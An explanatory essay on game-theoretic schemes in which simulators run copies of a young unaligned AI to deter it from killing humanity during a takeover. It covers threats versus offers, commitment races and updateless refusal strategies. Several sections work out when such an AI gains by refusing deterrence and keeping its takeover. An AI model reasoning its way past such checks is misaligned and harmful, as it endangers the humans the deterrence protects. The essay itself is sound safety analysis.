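Unlike the firm, which can see whether its competitors have stopped cutting prices, the simulators cannot see the worlds they hope to save, so they have to judge their policy by how AIs behave in their simulations. If nearly all of those AIs refuse, they have good evidence that the policy is failing, and under Gauthier's test they should stop. A young AI could therefore escape punishment if enough others also refused.

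### Why the disagreement matters to the simulators

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues against even a weaker version of Gauthier's view, on which past benefits can make it rational to act on a disposition. Suppose the slave would have died long ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, so that ignoring threats has been good for him overall even if it kills him now. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, and he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. On this view, he should still refuse and die. Parfit finds this absurd, since the slave has nothing to gain by acting on a disposition that has become disastrous.

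Gauthier had also argued that you cannot accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the intention or disposition, and that the harmful acts are unwelcome side effects. Being useful also does not make a belief true. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, the belief would be very useful but still false.

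Parfit has the stronger case if rationality is only about making things go well from now on. An updateless agent would reject that assumption.

This disagreement affects how long a punishment commitment is likely to last. If Gauthier is right, simulators can think about their policy for as long as they like and still carry it out, because they have no mistake to discover. If Parfit is right, they need something to stop them from acting on their better judgement. A false belief might do that until they found out it was false. Parfit points out that if you pay a hypnotist to give you such a belief, the hypnotist must also make you forget why you have it.

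Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* considers a possibility closer to Gauthier's, that rational agents can be *resolute*, or willing to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with what they now prefer. Such agents may not need to bind themselves by removing options or attaching penalties to them. Resolute simulators would not need a machine they could not switch off.

### The AI in the slave's position

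An AI that keeps refusing when it knows the simulators will punish refusal is in the same position as the slave, with the Earth in place of the coconut. Suppose it committed to refusing because it expected simulators to be responsive, but later becomes certain that they are bound to punish refusal. Parfit would say that making the commitment may have been rational but keeping it is not. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the AI should also give in, because refusing would leave it worse off than if it had never made the commitment.

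The AI could try to defend refusal as a policy, as the simulators can defend punishment, but it takes over its world only once, so it has no earlier successes to offset the loss. It would have to count what similar AIs gain in worlds where responsive simulators leave them alone. An updateless AI that wanted paperclips to exist anywhere could do this, and refusing would still be its best policy overall if fewer than one in five simulators were bound. An AI that cared only about its own survival would have no reason to accept destruction so that other AIs could benefit.

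By Parfit's standard, both sides would be irrational to carry out their commitments in a standoff. Simulators who punish a refusing AI waste a tenth of what they would have gained if it had spared humanity, while the AI loses five times what it would have lost by sparing humanity. The AI's mistake is therefore more serious, and it has a much stronger reason to reconsider. But the AI may have to keep refusing for only a few days, whereas the simulators may have a million years to change their minds.

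## Telling threats from offers

An AI that ignored everything simulators might do would be safe from their threats, but it would also pass up an offer of ten planets. A refusal commitment therefore has to specify what the AI will refuse, which requires a test for telling threats from offers. Philosophers have proposed several tests, mostly to explain coercion, but each has a flaw that matters here.

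### Worse than what?

Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines a *threat* as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an *offer* as a proposal to make them better off. The *baseline* is the situation against which "worse off" and "better off" are measured. In an armed robbery the baseline is obvious, because people normally keep both their money and their lives.

In a 1969 article, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines for judging whether a proposal is a threat or an offer, what would normally happen and what morality requires. Suppose a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. That is an offer compared with the usual beating, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick's rule was to use the baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten,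 so the proposal is a threat.

Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable standard for telling threats from offers. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a worse offer. According to a university ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", roughly what would happen if the person making the proposal played no part.

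The choice of baseline is especially awkward for a simulated AI, because without the simulators it would not exist. Nelson planned to shut down the copy if it attacked humanity and let it finish its calculation if it did not. This is an offer compared with never existing, since the copy runs for a while and may get its answer. But it is a threat compared with what the copy expected, which was to seize the Earth and finish the calculation undisturbed.

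Some philosophers use a moral baseline, on which a proposal is coercive only if it is illegitimate. By that standard, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is not coercing anyone, and simulators who stop an AI from killing people could say the same of themselves. But a rogue AI has no reason to accept human morality as its standard, and under Nozick's rule it could treat any proposal that would leave it with less than the world it expected to conquer as a threat.

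A moral baseline can also fail to classify blackmail as a threat. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting the crimes takes nothing the criminal is entitled to, yet the proposal still puts improper pressure on them.

### What the sender would do anyway

Asking what a suspected blackmailer would do if the victim could not be influenced makes blackmail easier to recognize. Someone who was going to the police anyway is not blackmailing anybody by mentioning it. By this test, a threat is an act the sender would choose only to influence the other party.

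This test concerns the sender. Accounts based on a baseline explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes, so *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls them "coercee-focused". Nozick's account has elements of both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, it requires that the coercer aims to keep the other person from doing something and that the coercer's claim makes doing it less desirable.

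The sender's motive is a good way to identify threats for an AI that commits to refusing them. If simulators would do something only to influence the AI, they have no reason to do it to an AI that cannot be influenced, unless they have already committed to doing it.

Employers also pay wages only to influence people, and nobody should refuse a salary on those grounds. The motive test therefore has to add that the act leaves the other party worse off, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline for comparison. The test is also lenient toward a nuisance that would have happened anyway. Suppose Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith proposes to change the habit for a fee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mention an account that counts this as coercive. But if Smith would have watched television even with no prospect of a fee, the motive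 test counts the proposal as an offer, and Jones gains nothing by resolving never to pay.

### Threats and warnings

Parfit instead distinguished threats from warnings. Suppose I say I will do X unless you do Y. This is a *threat* if doing X would be worse for both of us, and a *warning* if it would be worse for you but not for me. A colleague who says she will drive home without you unless you hurry is giving a warning, because waiting would make her late. If she says she will drive you both into a ditch unless you hurry, she is making a threat.

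Distinguishing warnings from threats is useful because people have their own reasons to do what they warn of, so ignoring a warning will not stop them. Your colleague will still leave the car park if you refuse to listen, but she may well not drive into the ditch, since she threatened to do that only to influence you.

The problem is that a sender can turn a threat into a warning by arranging to lose more if he doesn't carry it out. The baron in the earlier blackmail story would lose 100 by exposing his affair with the countess. If he first signs a contract to forfeit 200 if he isn't paid and still keeps quiet, he would lose less by exposing the affair, so his threat becomes a warning. An AI that ignored threats but heeded warnings would therefore have to give in to any simulators who had arranged a large enough forfeit. Parfit's definition also counts some ordinary bargaining as a threat,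 such as a union's announcement of a strike that would lose the workers their wages and the employer its production.

### The tests applied to simulations

The tests agree about torture but not about much else. The baseline in this table is never having been simulated.

| | Compared with the baseline | By the sender's motive | By Parfit's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Torturing the AI** | Threat | Threat | Threat |
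| **Ending the simulation** | Not a threat | Not a threat if it saves resources | Warning |
| **A server for refusing, ten planets for cooperating** | Offer | Server passes, planets fail | Neither |
| **Making more copies** | Depends on how the AI counts copies | Threat | Depends on how the AI counts copies |

Torture is worse for the AI than never existing, takes resources, and has no purpose except influence, unless the simulators are sadists. Simulators who enjoyed torturing AIs would do it anyway, so by Parfit's definition their announcement would be a warning rather than a threat.

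Ending the simulation looks harmless in the table because the table covers only the last step. Once a simulation is running, switching it off saves computing power, and simulators might do it whatever the AI had done. But they first have to start the simulation, and in the earlier game, starting one and then punishing the AI left the AI with −5 and the simulators with −1, when both could have had 0. By Parfit's definition, the whole plan is a threat even though its last step is only a warning. The AI should judge the whole plan, because its refusal might persuade simulators not to start a simulation but won't stop them from ending one.

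The server is partly meant to get past such tests. Matolcsi wants even an uncooperative AI to be glad it was created. His reasons are partly moral, but a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* adds that he does not want the bargaining to count as threats under decision theory. That is also why an AI that cares only about survival would keep up to a 25% chance of surviving after harming people unnecessarily, compared with 50% if it merely left them safe and free. A 25% chance is better than never existing, but an AI that expected to survive for certain would see it as a 75% chance of death.

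The motive test wrongly classifies the ten planets as a threat, for the same reason that it misclassifies wages. The simulators would hand over the planets only to influence AIs, but the AI has no reason to complain about receiving them.

### The dispute over extra copies

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares argued against threatening simulated AIs with torture. Matolcsi agreed, since he thought such threats immoral and probably ineffective. They disagreed most sharply about the copies, which the simulators make in great numbers so that a young AI will conclude that it is probably one of them. The copies are a harder case because nobody does anything unpleasant to them.

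Soares replied that this conclusion should not matter to an AI that cares about the universe outside its own experience. Suppose humanity survives in one world in a billion and simulates the AI a trillion times there. The AI might then conclude that it is a thousand times more likely to be in a simulation than in base reality. But if it wants as many paperclips as possible across all worlds, it only needs to compare how many each policy gets it. The number of simulations matters only if it changes how many paperclips the AI gets.

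Other AIs might care about their own experiences, weighted by how many copies have them. Soares thought the copies would influence such an AI, but only as a threat "in the technical sense", which he thought a sane reasoner would ignore. He considered the proposal a threat because the simulators would have no motive to make it to an AI that would refuse it, and because the AI's weighted experiences would be better if the simulators had never made it. He added that if the scheme needed an AI foolish enough to give in, the hard part would be building one with exactly that kind of foolishness.

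Matolcsi denied that he was threatening anyone. He argued that most AIs would be glad the simulators had made additional versions of them, and that even an uncooperative one would get a safe retirement on a server.

A simple example shows how both could be right. An AI in base reality can turn a million planets into paperclips, or one fewer if it spares humanity. Simulators make nine copies of it and give each copy ten planets if it spares the humans in its simulation, and none otherwise. The AI and its copies all choose the same policy.

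| | No copies made | Copies made, all refuse | Copies made, all spare humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total planets** | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,089 |
| **Average per AI** | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | about 100,009 |

An AI that cares about the total gains 89 planets from the scheme and loses nothing if it refuses, so Matolcsi is right that this is an offer. An AI that cares about the average loses about nine-tenths of what it had as soon as the simulators make the copies, and sparing humanity recovers only nine planets. It would much rather be an AI that simulators do not bother to copy, so Soares's description is accurate for this AI, even though each copy is better off than if it had never existed.

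The same table shows why shutdown alone would not deter an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips. If a copy gets nothing for good behaviour, switching it off doesn't reduce that number. Only the payment gives this AI a reason to cooperate, which supports Soares's conclusion that the effective part of the scheme is that surviving humans could pay the AI not to kill the others.

Soares at first rejected even the offer, then realized he had misread the proposal. He had thought the AI would have to give up its universe for a small reward elsewhere, when it had to give up only one planet. Ryan Greenblatt described a deal in which the AI gives up less than one part in 100 million of its universe and can expect to receive a millionth of another. Soares agreed that such an offer was worth something, but doubted that the survivors would have the resources to make it or could outbid everyone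 else. Greenblatt accepted that simulating an AI that weights its experiences by number of copies could be a threat, but thought it should be possible to make a deal with AIs that were happy to be simulated in return for a small share of the universe.

Matolcsi also accepted that a perfectly consistent AI would not care how the simulators divided the payment, so a million simulations paying ten planets each would be worth the same to it as one paying ten million. He preferred the million because a real AI might be less consistent and give more weight to the fact that it was probably in a simulation. That is a sensible precaution, but it uses the copies to influence AIs that the payment alone would not sway, and the copies are most likely to harm these AIs, judged by the AIs' own standards.

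An offer can also be unfair without being a threat. One commenter compared the scheme to looking at the result of a coin toss before inviting somebody to bet on heads at 99 to 1, since the simulators know which AIs are simulated and the AIs do not. The comparison is not quite right, because the simulators cannot collect from the real AI and cheat it of its winnings. Greenblatt's answer to a similar complaint was that the AI ends up with more resources on average. But the AI has to estimate that average itself, and a rule against threats will not stop it from estimating badly.

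### A game with a reward

Offering the AI a reward changes the earlier game considerably. Sparing humanity still lowers the AI's payoff by 1 and raises the simulators' by 10, and running the simulations still lowers the simulators' payoff by 1. Now suppose the simulators add a reward that raises the AI's payoff by 3 and lowers their own by 2. The reward's value to the AI, like the punishment's, already allows for the AI's doubt about whether it is in a simulation.

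If the AI accepts, it gets 3 − 1 = 2 and the simulators get 10 − 1 − 2 = 7. Both do better than the 0 each gets when the AI refuses and the simulators leave it alone. An AI can therefore commit to ignoring threats and still accept this deal, provided its commitment does not also block offers.

The simulators would rather use a threat that works than an offer that is accepted, because the threat gets them 9 and the offer gets them 7. But in the earlier example, when simulators bound themselves to punish, the threat worked on only half of all young AIs, and the simulators averaged 4.0. If they instead make offers, and simulate only AIs that would accept, they average 7 times the share that accept. They do better with offers if more than four in seven AIs (about 57%) accept.

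Simulators might also combine a reward with a punishment, which philosophers sometimes call a *throffer*. The AI can ignore the punishment and ask whether the reward alone would be enough. A reward worth 3 would be. With a reward worth 0.5, the AI would lose 0.5 by sparing humanity, so it should refuse if it wants to discourage threats, even though giving in would be better than losing 5. Otherwise, simulators could threaten punishment and offer almost no reward. This rule doesn't determine how large a reward the AI should hold out for, which is a separate bargaining problem.

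A smaller reward is not a punishment. Matolcsi would still give the AI two planets if it permanently left some humans alive and free, however many others it killed. He would give it ten planets on top of the usual ten if it improved Earth in ways that the inhabitants did not really mind. Like Frankfurt's merchant changing his price, he is changing the terms of an offer, and an AI that accepts none of these deals still has its server.

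Offers work only if the simulators are willing to give the AI something it wants. If an AI loved fox hunting above all else, Matolcsi would offer it thirty planets instead of ten, on condition that it hunted only robot foxes without feelings. Other AIs might want things so terrible that no acceptable substitute would satisfy them. Another AI might find existence miserable but not want to be shut down. Matolcsi would refuse to simulate such an AI, partly because it might regard the creation of miserable copies as a threat and not give in. An AI like that in base reality could then work out that its world was real, and that it could kill everyone without losing a reward.

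### Lowering the baseline

Simulators who know that an AI accepts offers and ignores threats have an incentive to make their threats look like offers. In the game, they could announce that they punish all young AIs by default, at a loss of 5 to each, and then offer an exemption to any that spares humanity. The AI would gain 4 by accepting, since it would lose 1 instead of 5. But the payoffs are the same as in the original threat, and the simulators have only moved the baseline from 0 to −5.

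Kiener reports David Zimmerman's view that an offer can coerce if the person making it also keeps the other person from something better, such as when an employer offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* points out that a sadist can always claim that cruelty is part of his normal baseline.

The AI's best defence is probably to combine the baseline with the motive test. It can compare each proposal with what the simulators would have done if they had known from the start that nothing could influence the AI. In the game, they would have run no simulations, so the baseline is 0. That makes the punishment a threat and the reward an offer, whatever the simulators call them. The rule also works against the baron's forfeit, because he would not have signed the contract if he had known that nothing could influence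 the countess.

This rule sometimes gives morally uncomfortable answers. Nozick's slave owner beats his slave for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour, so the rule counts a proposal to skip a day's beating in return for something as an offer. That does not excuse the owner, but the slave is right to treat the proposal as an offer, since refusing it would not stop the beatings. If the owner had started the beatings so that he could demand something for skipping them, the same proposal would be a threat.

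A young AI would find it very hard to know which kind of simulators it faced. A civilization might begin punishing AIs in order to sell exemptions, and its descendants might continue out of habit long after forgetting why. The rule also counts against Matolcsi's scheme if the AI cares about the average across its copies. If the simulators had no hope of influencing the AI, they would not have made the copies, and it would have kept its million planets. They may sincerely mean the ten planets as a gift, but for this AI the gift makes up for only a small part of a very large loss.

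## What goes wrong when a side commits too early

Writing a rule that distinguishes a gift from a disguised threat takes a lot of thought, and a commitment race discourages thinking. The more a young AI learns about simulators before it commits, the more its decision depends on theirs. Simulators have a similar reason to commit before they know which AIs they could deter. Either side may commit to something it would have rejected after another week of thought.

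### Kokotajlo's argument

*The Commitment Races problem* describes this danger for agents in general. Kokotajlo's argument has four steps:

1. Some agents choose entirely by expected consequences. They do not care how their options came about, for example whether someone's past malice left them with only bad ones.
2. Such an agent will threaten anyone who might give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat.
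3. Whoever commits first can therefore control much of what the other does, so each gains by committing as soon as possible.
4. An agent that commits sooner knows less when it does so. Two agents that commit in ignorance of each other can lock in an outcome that is disastrous for both.

The second step has exceptions. A child who hands over lunch money to a bully can expect to lose it again tomorrow, so even a child who cares only about consequences may refuse. Kokotajlo thinks this concern for reputation usually prevents trouble among humans, but that very high stakes can outweigh it. An AI may also see no need for a reputation if it doesn't believe there are other powerful agents around. That describes a young AI quite well, unless it expects demands from many civilizations.

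Kokotajlo compares the fourth step to the centipede game. Two players take turns either passing, which makes a pot of money grow, or taking most of the pot, which ends the game. Both would do well if they kept passing for a long time, but each would rather end the game one turn before the other does. Players who follow this reasoning back to the start take the money on the first turn. Agents in a commitment race would likewise do better if they all learned more before committing, but each has a reason to go first.

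Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes an AI to commit before it is intelligent enough to see the disaster coming, or at least before it has thought about the right things. Humans have some protection because they find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI might only have to alter its code. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it is fortunate that she couldn't make the threat binding. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he had been unable to commit to anything.

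### Two definitions of bullying

Even well-meant commitments can conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about commitment races, and each modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war because they define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand for more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

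The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are two standard ways to define a fair deal. The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

For example, suppose the AIs have 100 stars to divide, and the second AI can use at most 50. Under the Nash solution they get 50 each, because that division maximizes the product of their shares. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each gets two-thirds of the most it could use, which is about 67 stars for the first AI and 33 for the second.

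If the first AI has adopted the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the second the Nash solution, the first demands 67 stars and the second demands 50. Each regards the other as a bully and punishes it. They would have avoided this conflict if both had used the same solution, whichever one it was. If they had swapped solutions, they would have asked for 50 and 33 stars, leaving 17 unclaimed.

A reader of Kokotajlo's post had seen people do something similar. Groups trying hard to be rational had permanently stopped cooperating with each other because they had organized around slightly different principles.

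A young AI and its simulators could easily have the same problem. The simulators might sincerely resolve never to threaten anyone, but see ending a simulation as a fair response to mass murder. An AI that has sincerely resolved to refuse only threats might still see the whole simulation as a threat.

### What a young AI can get wrong

Kokotajlo has suggested giving an AI a constraint against being exploited. The AI would refuse any action that its built-in classifier labeled as giving in to exploitation. This is a sensible way to build a refusal commitment, but simulators who can run the whole AI could try millions of proposals until they found a threat that the classifier missed.

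Kokotajlo's solution is to have the classifier reject anything that even vaguely resembles the result of such a search. That might work against most opponents, but deterrence simulators always have a copy of the AI to experiment on. An AI with this rule would therefore have to reject everything they proposed, including ten planets. In the earlier game with a reward, it would get 0 instead of 2.

A narrower rule would let the AI accept the planets but make it easier to fool. For example, simulators could invent a punishment just to get the AI to make concessions in exchange for an exemption.

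The AI may also have considered only responsive simulators, in which case it will refuse without expecting bound ones to punish it. Kokotajlo pointed out that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in, but that others may still harm it. In a standoff, the simulators gain nothing from the AI, but they still punish it.

### What simulators can get wrong

Simulators who commit early have to guess how many AIs their commitment will influence. Ryan Greenblatt noted that an AI gives up the most by sparing humans during its takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be good at predicting anyone. If the simulators know that the AI's early actions don't depend on theirs, punishing it for those actions deters nobody, and in the game described earlier they lose 1 each time they punish.

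Greenblatt thought a binding commitment might still work if humanity specified it well. An AI can read a promise even if it can't predict the people who made it. But people are unlikely to specify a promise well if they write it before they know much about such AIs.

Simulators who commit first might also cause suffering for nothing, because they might have to keep staging takeovers with conscious victims even after learning that the AIs would refuse to comply anyway. Matolcsi would compensate simulated humans with an afterlife, but acknowledges that not everyone believes compensation can make up for every harm. Simulators would do better to settle that question, and to find out which simulated beings are conscious, before promising to run vast numbers of simulations.

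Matolcsi became more cautious after the discussion of his proposal. He agreed with Buck Shlegeris that nobody should make very direct commitments of this kind, because of the risk of blackmail, and that strong promises of specific actions should wait until people know how to handle that risk.

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised another danger, predicting that "fooling" young superintelligences would probably lead adult ones to retaliate. Matolcsi replied that he did not want to fool or threaten anyone, and was offering AIs deals that were good from their own point of view.

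Habryka's prediction is a single sentence about deception and doesn't explain who would retaliate or how, but the concern is reasonable. A mature AI might retaliate because it shares the young AI's goals, or because it wants to discourage anyone from exploiting AIs like its former self. Kokotajlo similarly warns that everyone else may join forces against agents who use aggressive strategies.

Even a small chance of retaliation could make it a mistake for simulators to commit to punishment. In the earlier example where half of all young AIs yielded, the simulators gained only 0.4 on average by committing. Suppose mature AIs might retaliate against committed simulators but would leave responsive ones alone. If retaliation lowered the simulators' payoff by 20, a 2% chance of it would cancel that gain.

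Simulators who learned that mature AIs might retaliate could stop punishing hostile AIs only if they had not committed to it, or had allowed for this exception in advance. They could also decide to ignore threats of retaliation, but then they would be in the same position as a young AI that ignores simulators.

### Why being updateless is not enough

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best under its *prior*, the probabilities it assigned before it received its evidence. It can think for as long as it likes before following that policy, so it seems to have no need to hurry, but the policy is only as good as the prior.

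Martín Soto argues that an agent faces a trade-off when choosing whether to let its actions depend on what it learns about others. If it does, it can adapt to them, but they can also manipulate it. Ignoring what it learns gives them less power over it, but it may then keep acting on a mistake.

A young AI's choice can depend on its prior. With the payoffs used earlier, it should refuse if it thinks that fewer than one in five simulators are bound. An AI that starts with an estimate of 10% therefore refuses, while one that starts with 30% gives in.

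Suppose both stick to these choices, while a third AI waits to learn what share of simulators are bound. The table gives each AI's average loss in two possible worlds.

| | 2% of simulators are bound | 40% of simulators are bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts at 10%, always refuses** | 0.1 | 2 |
| **Starts at 30%, always gives in** | 1 | 1 |
| **Decides after learning the share** | 0.1 | 1 |

The third AI does at least as well as the others in both worlds. The second AI could safely copy the third, because even if simulators knew that it was willing to reconsider, they could not make it lose more than it already does by giving in.

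An AI that refuses without checking how many simulators have committed to punishing it has a reason not to start checking. If simulators know that an AI will give in on learning that 40% of them have committed, more of them have a reason to commit. The AI's willingness to learn could therefore raise the number of committed simulators enough to make it give in. Simulators watching an AI that is certain to refuse have no such reason to commit.

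The first AI resembles Soto's earlier example of a stubborn, newly built superintelligence. Being stubborn reduces its loss from 1 to 0.1 if it is right that most simulators will adapt to it, but raises the loss to 2 if 40% of simulators were bound all along. It has a *trapped prior*, a starting belief that stops it from acting on the evidence that would correct it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't need to stay ignorant or fear information. Soto agreed that an updateless AI can read whatever it likes. But it decides in advance, using its prior, whether what it reads will change what it does. The first AI could read that 40% of simulators are bound, believe it, and keep refusing.

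The AI also can't escape this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. Soto points out that this decision would depend on all the facts, so others could influence the AI through it. When two updateless agents meet, each wants to settle its policy before the other does. Demski describes the result as a race to make the most uninformed decision.

### Would rational agents race at all?

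Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who appears committed. A sensible agent would respond to a greedy demand in a way that left the greedy party no better off, so making the demand early would gain nothing. He invented a decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who understood each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He recommends being just as suspicious of the claim that such beings would have to race to commit.

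Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AIs, thinks people too often treat bargaining as a prisoner's dilemma. Greater intelligence may help players trust each other enough to cooperate, but it doesn't settle who should swerve in Chicken, or whether the young AI or the simulators should get their way.

DiGiovanni also argues that Yudkowsky's approach works only if the other side adapts to it. Yudkowsky's sensible agent refuses to adapt to greedy demands because adapting would let others exploit it. The other side may refuse to adapt to the agent's idea of fairness for the same reason.

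Soto took this further by imagining a player who punishes others according to how far their idea of fairness is from its own. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents would not reward attempts to be one step cleverer than the other player. He said that if an opponent tried this while dividing $10 with him, he would refuse any offer below $9, and the opponent would have to accept the consequences. Soto answered that Yudkowsky would also lose the $1 he could have had.

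Early commitment is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's view. An agent that carries out a costly punishment may look foolish at the time, but as DiGiovanni says, it may have committed to the punishment when doing so looked beneficial. DiGiovanni expects such commitments to be rare, because an agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose. In the deterrence game, however, the simulators have little to lose by committing, since they lose only 1 in a standoff and hope to gain 9.

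Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he worried that the AIs people actually build might not be rational in this sense. The theories of rationality that experts usually recommend tell an agent to make the best reply to whatever others do. A young AI might adopt one of these theories, and by the time it could replace that theory with a better one, it might already be in a race to commit first.

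Kokotajlo later gave several reasons for optimism. Real agents don't start out making decisions purely by their consequences, and they will probably have learned or evolved some defences against exploitation, so threatening them is likely to waste resources. Also, most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is still uncommon because governments suppress it. He still kept the problem among his main priorities.

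Wei Dai was less hopeful. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He thought it plausible that everyone should just try to win the races as cleverly as they could, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural issue he did not know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution should have.

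Wei Dai also doubted that AIs would be much better at resisting threats than the humans they learn from. People give in to empty threats of hell, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. Giving in could harm AIs and their makers more than it harms people today. A human exploiter has to keep the victims alive and working, but a superintelligent one could demand that they build an AI with the exploiter's goals and let it take over.

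Soto argues that greater intelligence may not let an AI avoid these problems, because some tasks do not get easier as an agent improves. A better Go player finds it easier to beat humans, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. More intelligent agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to cheat. Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that superintelligences will easily avoid commitment races.

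Yudkowsky's view is more convincing for simulators than for a young AI. The simulators may have had millions of years to improve their reasoning before they run a deterrence simulation. A young AI has only just become able to take over its world, and may settle its policy long before it becomes the kind of agent Yudkowsky has in mind.

### Reconsidering without giving in

An agent could avoid some bad commitments if it could correct its oversights without yielding to every threat. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way to do this. It deals with possibilities an agent has never thought of, rather than ones it has considered and thinks unlikely. For example, a board-game player might plan carefully and then discover a new rule halfway through the game.

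A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to its plan when it discovers a possibility it hadn't considered. An *open-minded* one works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then switches to the policy that would have been best under the revised prior. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent still doesn't let its other evidence change the prior.

Macé and colleagues illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor who moves first. Alice loses 1 if she swerves while the predictor drives straight, and 10 if they crash. A normal predictor foresees what she will do and swerves if she would never swerve herself. A "crazy" predictor drives straight whatever she does.

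If Alice resolves never to swerve, her average loss is 10 times the chance that the predictor is crazy, so she should be willing to swerve if that chance is above one in ten. But suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors and resolves never to swerve. She is then surprised to see the other car coming straight at her.

A closed-minded Alice drives on, while an open-minded Alice realizes that the predictor may be crazy and asks what probability she should have assigned to that before the game began. If she answers one half, she swerves.

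A normal predictor can exploit this. It foresees that driving straight will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it drives straight. Alice then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing against the same predictor. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the best policy under its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the best policy, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

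An open-minded young AI that had committed to refusing before it thought of bound simulators could reconsider when it read about them. It would give in if it decided that it should have put their share above one in five from the start. Responsive simulators could exploit this by making sure that the AI read about bound ones, perhaps just in a forum post. But the AI would not have to believe everything in the post. It might learn of a possibility that it had missed and still judge for itself how likely that possibility should have seemed.

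Simulators could follow the same rule. If they committed to punishing refusal before it occurred to them that mature AIs might retaliate, they could later revise their prior and perhaps drop the commitment. Their threat would still have some force, because the rule would not let them spare an AI merely because it had refused. They knew from the start that some AIs would refuse.

Macé and colleagues leave open when an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded. It might do so because others could find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make the commitment more effective. A young AI that wanted simulators to notice its refusal might close its mind for this reason. LessWrong's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as allowing some probabilities to change without fully updating on evidence, but this doesn't settle which changes are safe.

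DiGiovanni points to a more basic limit of open-mindedness. It helps an agent that made a foolish commitment because it missed something, but not two agents who have thought of everything and still refuse to let their demands depend on each other's. They are still playing Chicken, and each will drive straight if its prior makes it confident enough that the other will swerve.

Kokotajlo suggested that an agent could also postpone thinking about its adversaries until it has found a good way to bargain, and learn from history in the meantime. Some societies have let people swear binding oaths, and many have developed ideas of fairness that allow strangers to get along without inviting exploitation. Soto likewise thinks an agent may be able to identify subjects that are usually safe to think about, and that humans could teach a young AI some of them before it makes a naive commitment.

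Simulators are especially well placed to delay committing. They could spend centuries studying consciousness, bargaining and the risk of retaliation before running their first simulation, whereas a young AI with rivals may have only weeks.

DiGiovanni would also leave most, but not all, decisions about bargaining to more capable AIs. Before it faces a conflict, an AI may need to convince others that it will cooperate, and its developers might have to start work on that early. They might also build a bad commitment into the AI before it is capable enough to object.

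## Ways to prevent or end the standoff

Some AIs and some simulators will probably commit too early, so it matters whether they can make a standoff less likely or less destructive. People have proposed several remedies, mostly for parties who can exchange messages or read each other's code. But simulators and a young AI in base reality never meet, and only the simulators can examine the other party.

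### Refusing only some of the time

Yudkowsky's way of making greed unprofitable was to accept a demand for $6 out of $10 with a probability just under 5/6. This is much better for the responder than rejecting every unfair split, because a responder offered $4 averages about $3.33 instead of nothing. The responder accepts even a demand for $9 almost five times in nine. The rule is fairly gentle because the other player may just have a different idea of what is fair.

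The victim of a threat can do the same by giving in slightly less often than would make the threat profitable. In the earlier blackmail story, the baron gains 10 if the countess pays and loses 100 if she doesn't, so she can pay slightly less than ten times in eleven without making his threat worthwhile. If he has bound himself to carry it out anyway, she loses about 18 on average, compared with 100 if she never pays.

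A young AI must give in much less often than the countess. In the deterrence game, bound simulators get 9 from an AI that yields and lose 1 on an AI that refuses. If the AI yields with probability *y*, they average 9*y* − (1 − *y*), or 10*y* − 1, so they lose on average only if *y* is below 1/10. An AI that yields one time in ten loses an average of 4.6 against bound simulators (0.1 from yielding and 4.5 from refusing), which is hardly better than the 5 it would lose by always refusing. The countess does better because the baron would suffer badly if he carried out his threat, whereas the simulators would lose very little.

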